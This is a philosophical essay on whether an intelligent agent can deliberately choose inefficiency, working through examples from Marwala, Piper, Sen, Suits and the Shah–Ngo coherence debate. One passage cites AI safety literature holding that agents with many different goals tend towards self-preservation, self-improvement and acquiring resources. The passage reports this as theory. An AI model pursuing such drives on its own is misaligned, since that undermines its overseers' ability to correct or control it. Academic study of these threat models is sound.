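# Can an intelligent agent coherently choose inefficiency?

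## What is the argument that an intelligent agent cannot choose inefficiency?

People waste money and time every day, mostly because they fail to notice or cannot help it. It is less clear whether anyone can waste them deliberately, which is a puzzle in the theory of practical rationality. Such a person would have to know of a way to get exactly what they want with less money or time, want nothing else, and still use more. People sometimes argue that no intelligent agent, human or artificial, can do this. They reason that an agent that uses more by mistake has not chosen waste, and one that does so for a reason gets something it wanted in return, so it has not wasted anything.

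No canonical text states the whole argument. The numbered version below is a reconstruction, and several of the writers it draws on had other purposes.

### The basic terms

An agent is anything that acts towards an end, or goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong suggests a rough test, which is that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is probably one of its goals. Some ends are only steps to others. If a woman flies to Cairo to see her mother, the flight is an instrumental end, wanted for what it leads to, and the visit is a final end, wanted for itself. A means is whatever brings an end about, such as her ticket.

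Efficiency is achieving a given end with the least use of some resource, so it is relative to both. A night bus from Johannesburg to Durban is efficient in money but inefficient in time, and it doesn't help a passenger who wants to go to Cape Town. Much of the argument's appeal comes from talking about "efficiency" without specifying either the end or the resource.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The standard example in writing on AI risk is an agent whose utility equals the number of paperclips in the universe. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats that one line as a full statement of what the agent cares about. It also cites, as a foundational theorem of economics, the result that every rational agent has a utility function that represents its preferences. "Rational" is a demanding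 condition here, since the proofs assume that the agent can rank any two outcomes and that its rankings never run in a circle.

Most choices have uncertain results, so decision theorists use expected utility, which is the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a direct flight to Cairo has a 90% chance of getting a traveller there fresh (utility 10) and a 10% chance of being cancelled (utility 0). Its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A slower connecting route is certain to get him there but leaves him tired, so its utility might be 8. By this measure, he should book the direct flight.

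Maximising, or optimising, means choosing an option at least as good as every other available option by some measure. Satisficing means accepting an option that reaches a set threshold without seeking the best. For example, a maximiser flying to Cairo checks every fare and buys the cheapest, while a satisficer with a threshold of 9,000 rand buys the first ticket they find below that price.

### Intelligence as a kind of efficiency

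Several writers on AI have defined intelligence in terms of efficiency. The argument would be weak if the two were clearly separate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, set out such a definition in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *Optimization* he starts from the power of a process to steer the world towards the states it prefers. He measures this power by counting the possible states that rank at least as high as the one the process produced, then dividing by the total number of possible states. A smaller fraction means more optimisation power. The logarithm to base 2 of the fraction's reciprocal gives the power in bits, so a process that hits a one-in-a-million target exerts about 20 bits. Yudkowsky did not think this power alone measured intelligence, because natural selection has hit some very small targets but took billions of years to do so. He therefore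 proposed dividing the power by the resources used, and wrote that intelligence "is efficient optimization". Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, adopted the same ratio as a working definition, while granting that it was imprecise.

A measure of intelligence has to account for resources in some way. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that if the measure ignores them, the best algorithm is usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility in turn, and hardly anyone would call that intelligent. Counting resources can still seem odd when two programs solve the same problem equally well and one uses twice the memory, because the extra memory looks like a fact about what the program needs to run, not about how clever it is.

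Yudkowsky soon conceded that simply dividing optimisation by resources was the wrong way to account for them. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence* he compares a mind that gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion calculations with a mind that gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratio is the same, but because bits are logarithmic, the second mind has hit a target about a trillion times smaller with only double the computing. Yudkowsky thought the second was probably better designed. He settled for a ranking in which, of two minds with the same resources, the one that performs better is the more intelligent. More important for this argument, a commenter on the post pointed out that something is a resource only if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another. Efficiency is therefore worth measuring for intermediate goals, but it makes no sense to ask how efficiently an agent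 pursues everything it ultimately wants. A courier firm, for example, saves fuel because the savings pay for more deliveries. Once everything the firm cares about is counted, the fuel is already included, and the only remaining question is how well the firm did.

Armstrong goes further than Yudkowsky on terminology. He thinks "intelligence" has too many connotations and would prefer "efficiency", instrumental rationality, or the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He keeps the word "intelligence" because it is well established, but says he uses "intelligent agent" and "efficient agent" as synonyms.

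"An intelligent agent that chooses inefficiency" is not a contradiction, although that substitution makes it sound like one. Armstrong and Yudkowsky define an ability, and an agent can have an ability without always using it. A sprinter who walks to the shop is still a sprinter. To conclude that an agent able to find the best means will take them, one needs a further premise about what agents do with their abilities, and no definition of intelligence supplies that premise.

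Patel (2026) raises a different objection to the definition in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*: if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Dictators get what they want largely because they command other people. This objection is stronger against definitions that measure intelligence by results than against one that holds resources equal, as Yudkowsky's revised ordering does. The argument about inefficiency requires only that intelligence include skill in finding ways to achieve one's goals, which Patel's example does not contradict.

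### A second, technical sense of "efficient"

Writers on AI safety also use "efficient" in a sense that doesn't refer to resource use. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, defines an agent as instrumentally efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if its strategy always does at least as well by the agent's own preferences as the best strategy the observer can think of.

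Arbital gives a test for predictions about a very capable paperclip maximiser. If somebody predicts that the machine will follow strategy X, which yields a certain number of paperclips on average, and an observer thinks of a strategy Y that yields more, the observer can conclude that the machine will not follow X, unless Y has an unexpected flaw or X is unexpectedly good. The machine may not follow Y either, because it may have found something better still. An ordinary player facing a strong chess program is already in this position, and when the program makes a strange move, the player can sensibly infer that the move is good.

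Such a program might draw as much electricity as a small town and still be instrumentally efficient relative to that player, as long as winning is its only end. A pocket chess computer that loses every game uses little power but is not efficient in Arbital's sense. Confusing this sense with frugality makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the inference "if it looks like a mistake, I have probably missed something" is often sound for efficiency in Arbital's sense but does not show whether an agent will use resources sparingly.

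Arbital assumes that the observer knows the agent's preferences, so its list of explanations for a surprising move leaves out the possibility that the agent wants something else. Arbital also counts no known agent as instrumentally efficient outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. Companies fail the test, because a firm's share price often jumps when it drops a policy that much of the market had long known to be a blunder. People and firms can be intelligent in any ordinary sense and still be far from efficient in Arbital's sense.

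### The argument, step by step

The argument can now run as follows.

1. Intelligence is skill in achieving ends.
2. An agent that understands its own intelligence can see when a better means to its end is open to it.
3. If the agent passes over the better means, it does so either in error or for a reason.
4. If it does so in error, it has fallen into inefficiency and has not chosen it.
5. If it does so for a reason, the choice serves some end of the agent's and is efficient for that end.
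6. So an agent that understands its own intelligence never coherently chooses inefficiency.

Marwala (2019), in *Relative rationality*, illustrates the argument with an imagined man called Thendo, who wants to go from Johannesburg to Cairo. British Airways flies there directly, but Thendo flies via London on the same airline, at twice the cost and with no more comfort. His only aim is to reach Cairo. Marwala concludes that Thendo is irrational because he has chosen lower utility over higher.

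Suppose first that Thendo had not heard of the direct flight. Then step 4 applies, because he did his best with what he knew, and nobody would say that he chose inefficiency. Now suppose that he flew through London to spend an hour with his sister, who works at Heathrow. Then step 5 applies, because his end was to reach Cairo and see his sister on the way, and the London route may well be the most efficient means to that. The same holds for almost any other reason, such as enjoying long flights, collecting air miles or wanting to annoy the colleague who approves his expenses. Each reason changes what he is trying to achieve, so a route that would be inefficient for just reaching Cairo is efficient for his actual end.

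Marwala describes Thendo as knowing about the direct flight and wanting nothing in London, yet flying through London anyway, so Thendo fits neither version. A defender of the argument has to say that such a man is impossible and that the story leaves out either a mistake or a motive. Marwala instead calls Thendo irrational, which is a criticism of someone who could exist.

Picking one of two equally good options is a different case and does not undermine the argument. Marwala adds a Lufthansa flight from Johannesburg to Cairo at the same price as the British Airways one, and Thendo values the two equally. Whichever he takes, he has maximised, because no better option was open to him. Marwala suggests that a machine in this position should choose at random to avoid a deadlock, and he counts such ties among his grounds for calling rationality subjective. But a tie shows only that maximising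 does not always determine a single action.

Step 2 claims more than it seems to. An agent may understand its own intelligence very well and still have no idea that a better means exists, just as a chess player can know how good they are without knowing the winning move. Arbital gets something like step 2 only by stipulating that an efficient agent can conceive of any useful strategy a human could. We can grant the step here, because the interesting case is an agent that does see the better means.

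A commenter on Arbital's article posted a short proof that closely resembles steps 3 and 4. The commenter reasons that a superintelligence would never knowingly be biased, since it would correct any bias it knew of. It would also be better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so if people could predict such an error, the superintelligence could too, and would already have removed it. This is fairly persuasive for beliefs, because someone who notices that their estimate is ten per cent too high has more or less stopped holding it. Actions are different, because a smoker can correctly judge that he would do better to stop and still light another cigarette. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and it is an awkward case for step 3, because the smoker has made no mistake about the facts and thinks his own reason for smoking is too weak. A defender can answer that "error" covers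 failures of will as well as failures of knowledge. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the step much less informative.

The blog post *Steelmanning Inefficiency* identifies the problem with step 5. It tries to make the strongest case for a view its author did not hold, and complains that the defence of efficiency "cannot be wrong". If a drive for efficiency goes badly, its defenders can always reply that it was not efficient enough and call for better measures and incentives. One respondent accepted this criticism but saw no harm in it. A patent office also gives the same answer to every design for a perpetual motion machine, and is right each time.

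The comparison is a good one, but it also exposes a weakness in step 5. The patent office relies on a law of physics that experiments could have refuted, whereas no choice could ever count against step 5, because we are free to credit an agent with a new end after each surprising choice. A commenter on *Optimization* saw the same danger in Yudkowsky's own definition, since without some limit on which preferences we consider, we can explain any behaviour as the optimisation of something. Yudkowsky answered that it is worth ascribing preferences to a system when they let us make predictions in advance. By that test, "he likes going through London" has content if it leads us to expect Thendo to go through London next time, or to pay something to do so, but it explains nothing if it only redescribes the ticket he has already bought. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self,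 Volume I*, resists step 5 differently, by treating efficiency as one value among several that an agent may legitimately choose.

### Neighbouring paradoxes

Similar puzzles do appear in the literature. Gaifman (1999), in *Self Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, studies situations in which choosing an option affects whether the choice satisfies the norm that guides it. A paradox follows when the act of choosing breaks the norm whichever option the agent picks. An agent whose only aim was to fail at its own aims would be in roughly that position. Thendo is not, because booking the direct flight would satisfy any ordinary norm of thrift.

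Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* discusses agents with limited powers of thought, who seem able to act irrationally as a result of deliberating rationally. More recently, *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (2026) described a puzzle about freedom in which an ideal optimiser always acts rationally and therefore predictably, so it is not an agent if agency requires unpredictability. These works share with the present argument the idea that perfect rationality may undermine something we expect of agents, but none of them contains the dilemma between error and reason.

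### Three claims in one conclusion

"Never coherently chooses inefficiency" can mean several things, and people who find the argument convincing may not all be convinced of the same one.

On one reading, the argument makes the conceptual claim that nobody can describe a deliberate choice of inefficiency without contradiction. This claim is very strong, and a single coherent description would refute it. The agent described would need to have an end, see a better means to it, make no mistake, have no other end that the worse means serves, and still take the worse means. The agent would not need to be sensible. Marwala's Thendo is a candidate, and a defender of the claim has to find the contradiction in his story without simply inserting a hidden motive.

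The normative claim is that an intelligent agent can choose inefficiency, but that doing so is always irrational. Marwala holds something like this view. *Optimization and Beyond*, which won the Isaac Levi Prize in 2023, opens with an idea accepted by people who otherwise disagree, that you should do your best in the situation you are in. On this view, rational agents ought to choose the best option whenever there is one, whatever ultimately matters. Economists commonly go further and hold that rationality implies optimisation. *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* rejects that view and collects arguments from rational choice theory which suggest that optimising is irrational in some circumstances.

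The normative claim already allows for foolish agents, so a coherent but foolish traveller does not refute it. Refuting it requires an agent who sees a better option, turns it down, and cannot fairly be criticised for doing so. The claim, as *Optimization and Beyond* frames it, is also qualified by "whenever there is one", so it does not apply when no option is best, either because the options cannot all be compared or because there is always a better one.

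The conceptual and normative claims are in tension, because a rule against choosing inefficiency forbids nothing if nobody can choose it. The six-step argument is persuasive partly because it switches between the two claims. The word "error" in step 4 sounds like a criticism, but according to step 5 there was never anything to criticise. Some definitions of rationality and intelligence make this switch easier. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a perfectly rational agent as one that acts at every instant to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has. It also mentions Doyle's 1983 proposal to define AI as the computational study of rational behaviour, which in effect equates rational behaviour with intelligence. For anyone who accepts both definitions, an irrational choice is unintelligent by definition, so the claim that an intelligent agent should not choose inefficiency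 becomes the claim that it cannot.

The stability claim is that, over time, an intelligent agent that does not optimise will turn itself into one that does, or something that optimises will replace it. The usual argument for this is that self-improvement helps with almost any goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists self-improvement, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources, among the instrumental goals that agents with very different final goals are likely to share. The review notes exceptions, mostly where other agents respond to what an agent is like. For instance, an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then deal with it more readily.

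Armstrong sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be much less efficient!" An agent with that goal could start at any level of intelligence, he says, but "it won't stay there long", and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent in the first place. According to the stability claim, an agent that is merely relaxed about optimising will end up as an optimiser. Armstrong's example shows instability in the opposite direction, because his agent loses its intelligence by achieving its goal.

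Whether that prediction is right depends on how agents modify themselves and what competes with them, so analysing the word "inefficient" cannot settle it. Refuting it would take an agent that can modify itself, does not optimise, and stays that way through many modifications and among rivals that do optimise. Thendo does not refute it, because even if he is conceivable and blameless, he could still hand his bookings next year to a program that always buys the cheapest seat.

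## Is inefficiency chosen for a reason still inefficiency?

We can test the conceptual claim by imagining someone whose job is to be inefficient. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes Reginald, a mole in a local government bureaucracy whose assignment is to impede its work as fully as possible. He does this by flooding himself and his staff with useless paperwork. A defender of the argument can easily answer this much of the story by saying that the paperwork is a very inefficient way to get permits issued but an efficient way to sabotage the office, which is Reginald's aim.

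### Reginald and the efficiency expert

Piper does not dispute that reply and asks how Reginald produces the paperwork. He could convince his superiors that more forms would be useful, or he could print the forms himself and hope that his staff use them. He chooses persuasion, which works better. He could persuade his superiors with an eloquent case or with a few tactless remarks about their record-keeping, and he chooses eloquence. To be eloquent he ought to rehearse, and he knows that without rehearsal he will forget some of his arguments and deliver the rest with less polish. But rehearsing is boring, so he chooses the less effective method and improvises.

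Reginald has now knowingly taken a worse means to his end. Piper's imagined opponent, an "efficiency expert", answers that Reginald also wanted to avoid boredom and preserve his personal style, and that improvising achieves both efficiently. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, the chapter that contains the story, Piper then asks by what means Reginald efficiently achieves relying on his wits, and the expert can only answer that he does it by relying on his wits.

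She thinks the expert has confused two relations between an action and an end. In the first, the action causes the end, which is a separate event. The superiors' agreement is an effect of Reginald's speech, and a better speech would have made it more likely, so it makes sense to ask how efficient the speech was. In the second, the end is only a new description of the action. Reginald's improvising is the same thing as his relying on his wits, not a cause of it, and he cannot do that more or less efficiently. In this sense, every deliberate action is a perfect means to doing that very thing.

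I think the diagnosis is right, but it doesn't address everything the expert said. Boredom is a state of mind that an hour of rehearsal would cause and an hour at the pub would not, so avoiding it is a real effect of skipping the rehearsal, and the expert can fairly count it. But the expert hasn't shown that skipping the rehearsal was the *best* way to avoid boredom. Suppose Reginald knew that he could rehearse with an amusing friend and enjoy it. Improvising would still serve his wish not to be bored, but it would no longer be an efficient way to get both sabotage and an interesting afternoon. Step 5 of the argument moves from "the choice serves some end of the agent's" to "the choice is efficient for that end", but plenty of choices serve an end without serving it well.

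The expert can look for another reason, such as Reginald finding the friend tiring. That may be true, and we could check it. But if the expert insists in advance that there is always such a reason, eventually the only one left will be that Reginald wanted to do it that way, which just redescribes his choice.

The expert might also point to words such as "most", "fully" and "successfully". We can always ask how fully Reginald achieved his aim, whatever it was, so perhaps he is always maximising something. Piper replies that if achieving an end successfully counts as achieving it efficiently, then anyone who does what they meant to do acts efficiently, and "efficiently" no longer distinguishes one deliberate act from another. She cites the economist D. M. Winch, who defined utility as whatever the consumer tries to maximise and called the result a truism that "is completely general and cannot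 be false".

### Efficiency as one manner among others

Piper instead treats efficiency as a meta-end, an end about how someone achieves their other ends, which she calls object-ends. In her example, Gladys wants an education. She goes to college because that is an efficient way to get one, and she picks a college with a socially progressive reputation because she wants to keep her integrity. Efficiency and integrity are both meta-ends here, and Gladys could have cared about either without the other.

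Piper's test for whether someone has efficiency as an end gives efficiency some content. A person intends an end, at least minimally, if discovering that an action hinders it would motivate them to refrain from the action, other things being equal. They needn't have the end consciously in mind. If Gladys cares about efficiency, learning that a college takes two years longer than its rivals to teach the same things will make her less inclined to go. Someone else might be unmoved by the same news, so whether or not a person aims at efficiency is an ordinary question about that person.

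Piper herself gives a good argument that efficiency is still special. Resources are limited and people have other uses for them. Even an agent with a single end, such as making money, and more than enough resources to achieve it would have a reason to be careful. Those resources would still be finite, and the end might require several intermediate steps, so squandering resources on one step could leave too little for another. This explains why almost every agent has some reason to be thrifty. But an agent can also have a stronger reason not to bother, and the argument doesn't determine how the two reasons compare in a particular case.

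Piper also draws the stronger conclusion that either no action can fail to be efficient, which makes the requirement to act efficiently for a single end vacuous, or the concept of efficiency is inconsistent. The charge of vacuity seems to me much more damaging. We can consistently say that Reginald's paperwork is efficient for sabotage and inefficient for issuing permits, as long as we always name the end.

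### A utility function for any behaviour

The same problem of vacuity appears in the mathematics of utility. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible sequence of events, and a history is a complete sequence of the agent's observations and actions. For any policy at all, we can define a utility function *U* over histories *h*:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the policy prescribes, and *U*(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

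An agent that follows the policy is certain to produce a history worth 1, so its expected utility is 1. No history is worth more, so no other policy does better. The agent therefore maximises expected utility, whatever the policy is.

A robot could have a policy of twitching at random. If we count the output of its random number generator among its observations, each twitch follows from a rule, and the robot perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to histories with exactly those twitches. In the same way, a traveller who flies from Johannesburg to Cairo via London for no reason counts as an optimiser.

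Scoring each history as all-or-nothing removes an incentive to disobey. Suppose the robot instead earned a point for every step at which it obeyed, and its policy required it to switch itself off at noon. If the policy also specified what to do in the afternoon if it was still running, the robot could score more by disobeying once at noon and then obeying all afternoon.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against an argument of Yudkowsky's, in a dispute that Richard Ngo describes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Yudkowsky had claimed that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us. A coherent agent has a complete ranking without circles and meets two conditions on gambles, continuity and independence, so it behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky reasoned that agents that break these conditions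 do needlessly badly in ways that are easy to calculate, and that strong enough optimisation would remove such lapses. Shah objected that any behaviour fits some utility function, so it isn't much of a prediction to say that an advanced agent will look like a utility maximiser.

Ngo mostly agrees with Shah, after asking what the utility function is defined over. He considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. Yudkowsky uses this kind of loop as an example of incoherence, because the traveller is $150 poorer and back where she began. But if utility is defined over entire histories of the world, she may just prefer histories in which she travels in a circle, and no set of choices could show that she is incoherent.

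We could try to fix this by letting utility depend only on the state of the world at a moment. In Ngo's version, the utility of a state is a fixed value for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there, and a coherent agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. By this standard the traveller seems incoherent, because she could have stayed in San Francisco and kept her money.

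Unfortunately, it also rules out some ordinary aims. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to tell whether she succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play all of a great song, and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while wrongly believing he had played the rest.

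Even with this fix, the traveller may not count as incoherent. She never returns to exactly the same state, since she is older and now remembers San Jose. If her utility function can take account of such differences, her choices are consistent. Ngo concluded that we should give up on formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and use the vaguer, admittedly subjective idea of goal-directedness. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument.

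Some respondents accept the construction but deny that it matters much. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends it to every object in the universe, since a rock perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the rock causes and 0 to everything else. But it argues that if it is a *good idea* to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person using the model. This is close to Yudkowsky's own test of whether the preferences we ascribe help us to predict. A chess program's utility function can be as short as "win" and still help us anticipate many moves, whereas the twitching robot's is about as long as the list of its twitches and doesn't help us predict the next one.

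AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also restates the case of the twitching creature, and replies that the coherence arguments still describe a pressure towards having goals, even if they don't prove that every agent has them. In practice, a machine can't store a separate value for every possible history because there are far too many, and a developer who trains a system by scoring its results will tend to train away wasteful trips in a circle.

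Realistic limits on utility functions therefore restore content to "this agent maximises utility", because they make it possible for an agent to fail. If we allow only functions that are short, or that concern things people recognise as important, then some behaviour maximises none of them, and whether an intelligent agent ever behaves like that depends on how someone built it. Without such limits, every agent maximises some utility function, including the twitching robot, so we learn nothing about an agent's intelligence from the fact that it maximises one. The robot also has no reason for twitching, so an agent's behaviour can fit a utility function without the agent acting for a reason.

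### When are two options the same?

Similar trouble arises with much simpler choices. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who wants as much cake as she can have without taking the largest slice. She takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small.

Her choices break a condition that Sen called alpha. If an agent chooses an option from a set, it must also choose that option from any subset that contains it. Philippe Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* repeats Sen's illustration that a world champion from Pakistan must also be the champion of Pakistan. The guest chooses the medium slice from all three, but the small slice when the large one is gone. If her options are simply slices of cake, no ranking can produce both choices, because she would have to rank the medium slice both above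 and below the small one.

The guest turns out to be maximising if the description of each option includes whether the slice is the largest on offer. Suppose the large, medium and small slices get 3, 2 and 1 points for size, and whichever is the largest on offer loses 5. When all three are available, they score −2, 2 and 1, so she takes the medium. When only the medium and small are available, they score −3 and 1, so she takes the small.

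Both descriptions of her options are accurate, so whether she optimises depends on which one we choose. The fuller description seems fair because manners are a real motive that also affects her other choices. We can predict from it that she will take the largest slice when nobody is in the kitchen. We could also distinguish "medium slice, offered on a Tuesday" from "medium slice, offered on a Wednesday". Distinctions like this would make almost any pattern of choices consistent, but they wouldn't help us predict any. Ngo makes the same point with ice cream. If you refuse one and then accept the same offer a second later, most people would call your preferences inconsistent, although strictly speaking the second offer is of an ice cream plus the memory of having refused one.

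Sen paired alpha with another condition, beta, which requires that if two options tie in a small set, then in any larger set containing it either both are chosen or neither is. Mongin finds beta much less compelling than alpha. He describes someone deciding which of three jobs to apply for, who at first compares them in pairs and finds each pair tied, but picks one when considering all three. There seems to be nothing wrong with deliberating this way. Mongin adds that he cannot think of a harmless case that keeps beta and breaks alpha, but Sen's guest seems to be one. She breaks alpha out of politeness, and she cannot break beta because none of her choices is a tie.

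Mongin mainly asks whether rationality and optimisation imply each other. He notes that in ordinary language, a rational person chooses appropriately in the circumstances or acts on good reasons. Optimising, in the economist's sense, means ranking all the options without cycles and choosing one from the top. Optimisation does not simply follow from rationality in the ordinary sense. This is a difficulty for step 5, which infers efficiency from the mere presence of a reason.

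In one of his examples, a man notices only temperature differences of at least three degrees. He is indifferent between a bath at 17°C and one at 19°C, and between 19°C and 21°C, but he prefers one of the extremes to the other. A utility function that gave equal numbers to baths he is indifferent between would have to give all three the same number, so it could not represent his preference. Nobody would call him irrational for this, because it results only from the limited sensitivity of his skin.

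Economists often defend optimisation by shifting from the claim that the agent optimises to the claim that a theorist can describe any seemingly rational act as optimising. Mongin thinks a successful criticism has to address both claims, and his best attempt concerns the resources that optimising requires.

Suppose a firm can find its ideal output with a calculation that costs 15 and leads to a profit of 100 before that cost, or can use a rule of thumb that costs 2 and leads to 95. The calculation nets 85 and the rule of thumb nets 93, so the rule of thumb is the better method even though it doesn't find the ideal output. In Mongin's notation, a first-level rule picks the decision *d* that maximises *U*(*e*, *d*) in circumstances *e*. A second-level rule picks the first-level rule *r* that maximises *U*(*e*, *r*(*e*)) − *C*(*e*, *r*), where *C* is the cost of using *r*. The two levels may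 recommend different decisions. There is also always a higher level, because comparing the methods costs something, and so does deciding whether to compare them.

He thinks a regress of this kind is harmless if the recommended decision stays the same from some level upwards. If the decision keeps changing, he argues, optimising can be positively irrational. The example also makes it harder to say what "efficient for that end" means. The firm's rule of thumb is inefficient if we ignore the cost of thinking and efficient if we include one layer of it, so a defender who calls a choice efficient has to say how many layers to count.

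### Games and crystal

In all these cases the agent accepts a worse means because of something else, such as boredom or good manners. Games are a harder case, because players want the less efficient means itself. Bernard Suits (1978) defined playing a game in *The Grasshopper* using four elements, and golf illustrates all of them.

| Element | In golf |
|---|---|
| A goal that one can describe without mentioning the game | The ball is in the hole |
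| Means that the rules permit | Hitting the ball with a club |
| Rules that forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones | No carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in |
| An attitude of accepting the rules because they make the activity possible | The golfer wants to play golf |

The fourth element separates the golfer from someone who merely puts up with a rule. A man who walks round a lawn because of a "keep off the grass" sign would be pleased if the groundskeeper removed it. The golfer fully understands that carrying the ball would be more efficient, but she wants it to stay forbidden and would not be pleased to hear that it was now legal.

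In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), C. Thi Nguyen offers an account of why people do this. Some people play because they value winning. Others engage in what he calls striving play, in which they adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. This reverses the usual relationship, in which we accept the means because we want the end. A striving player has to try to win, because a half-hearted game is no struggle, so she looks for the most effective legal moves. But she would be disappointed if her opponent resigned at the start, even though that would be the easiest way to win.

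Manufacturers sometimes claim a similar attitude. Waterford, the crystal company, has boasted of taking 1,120 times longer than necessary to make a glass. A machine needs 45 seconds, so Waterford takes 14 hours. Piper isn't persuaded that this is a rejection of efficiency, and I agree. If the company's end is to sell expensive glasses, the 14 hours may be an excellent investment, because customers pay more for hand-made crystal and like to hear how long it took. The slow work helps to cause the sale, but the sale is a separate event. If glasses made in 10 hours would have sold as well at the same price, which we could in principle check, Waterford would have a reason to speed up.

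A glass-cutter who loves the work for its own sake would be closer to Suits's golfer. "Necessary" in the advertisement means necessary for producing a glass of some kind, but this cutter wants to cut one by hand. The machine isn't a quicker way to do that, because a glass it makes isn't cut by hand.

Piper's distinction shows what is wrong with the defender's reply that the golfer's end is to play golf, and that walking round the course with a bag of clubs is an extremely efficient way to do so. Hitting the ball with clubs under the rules is what playing golf consists of, and doesn't cause a separate event called playing golf. Calling it an efficient means to playing golf therefore adds nothing to the statement that she is playing golf.

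The reply does work for other parts of her afternoon, which involve causes. If she plays to lose weight, golf is a means to weight loss, and possibly a poor one compared with running. If she wants a low score, a better swing is a more efficient way to get it. A golfer may care about both at once, and the defender can fairly ask how efficiently she pursues each. But if someone plays for the sake of playing, "efficiently" doesn't apply to that end, and it is a mistake, even if a harmless one, to call her efficient in pursuing it.

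Whether golf refutes the conceptual claim depends on what we measure inefficiency against. If the measure is getting the ball into the hole, the golfer deliberately chooses inefficiency, and Suits has described her without contradiction. But she doesn't want the ball in the hole by just any means, so measured against everything she wants, she has given up nothing. A defender of the claim will say it was always about everything the agent wants. That is reasonable, but the question is then whether anyone can knowingly fail to choose what best serves their goals as a whole, which is no longer a question about efficiency in the ordinary sense.

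### Maximising over all of an agent's ends

Piper uses "efficiency" for the pursuit of a particular end and "utility-maximization" for ordering all of one's ends into a "coherence set", so that they fit together as well as possible. Her example is Myrtle, who wants to live simply. For her this may mean weaving her own cloth, chopping firewood and drawing rainwater from a bucket on the fire escape, all of which take a lot of time, so she has to decide how much efficiency to give up for simplicity. Piper thinks that asking whether being efficient maximises Myrtle's utility, though it sounds paradoxical, is no odder than asking whether satisfying a particular desire would be satisfying. Efficiency goes into the calculation as one of the things Myrtle may value.

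This looks like a much better version of the defender's view, because it allows people to be inefficient at particular tasks but still requires them to maximise overall. It also seems to have definite content, since an agent could fail to maximise. Piper doubts that a defender who wants the requirement to apply to every action can allow for failure.

Her test case is Sylvester, who has to choose between being a dentist and a poet, and would also like to make a lot of money. He decides he would be happier overall as a rich dentist. But he then finds himself writing poems, going to readings, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his practice. This troubles him, and he already regrets the cavities he won't fill and the cruises he won't take.

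A utility theorist could say that Sylvester is failing to maximise, and Piper thinks this is the answer they should give. But it treats his conduct as a possible failure, so it gives up the conceptual claim in favour of the normative one. The theorist could instead say that Sylvester's behaviour proves he has reordered his ends and now puts poetry first. But if pursuing an end always reorders a person's ends in its favour, nobody can violate their own ordering. Or the theorist could say that poetry isn't truly his end, but this seems implausible because he edits a magazine.

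Piper goes further and argues that Sylvester may be rational. An end that loses out in the ranking can remain a longing strong enough to act on, and may matter more to him in its own way even as it falls in the ranking. She says it would assume the point in dispute to reply that anything strong enough to move him must really rank highest. She also thinks replacing maximising with satisficing wouldn't avoid the problem. Herbert Simon, who proposed satisficing, allowed an agent's standards to drop when its search fails, so whatever the agent ends up with tends to become satisfactory.

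I am less sure than Piper that Sylvester is rational. He is deeply troubled by what he is doing and sounds at least partly like the smoker who thinks he ought to stop. Piper's claim that some ends are important in a way no ranking captures also needs support from the wider debate about values that can't be put on a common scale. But Sylvester's case counts against the conceptual claim even if he is a fool, because a counterexample only has to be possible.

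The defender needs grounds for saying that Sylvester's ranking has changed, and evidence could come from more than the poems. Suppose Sylvester asks his receptionist to lock his notebooks away during surgery hours, and pays a friend a fine whenever he cancels a patient's appointment. That would suggest that he still ranks dentistry first and is failing to act on it. If he felt relieved when the practice closed, the defender's claim would be more plausible.

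Piper also argues in the opposite direction. She claims that maximising utility would be an incoherent end if every agent had to place it above all others.

1. Suppose that maximising utility is a necessary end for every agent. It then ranks permanently above all the agent's other ends, and the agent may never revise it or sacrifice it for them.
2. In a theory of this kind, ranking an end highest implies that it has lower opportunity costs than any alternative, which means that the agent gives up less by pursuing it.
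3. That comparison presupposes that the agent could do without the end, and step 1 has ruled this out.
4. So the end both does and does not rank above all the others.

She adds that nobody could justify such an end to an agent. Telling someone to maximise utility because doing so maximises utility would be circular, and the theory contains no other kind of reason. The end would therefore be arbitrary as well as inconsistent.

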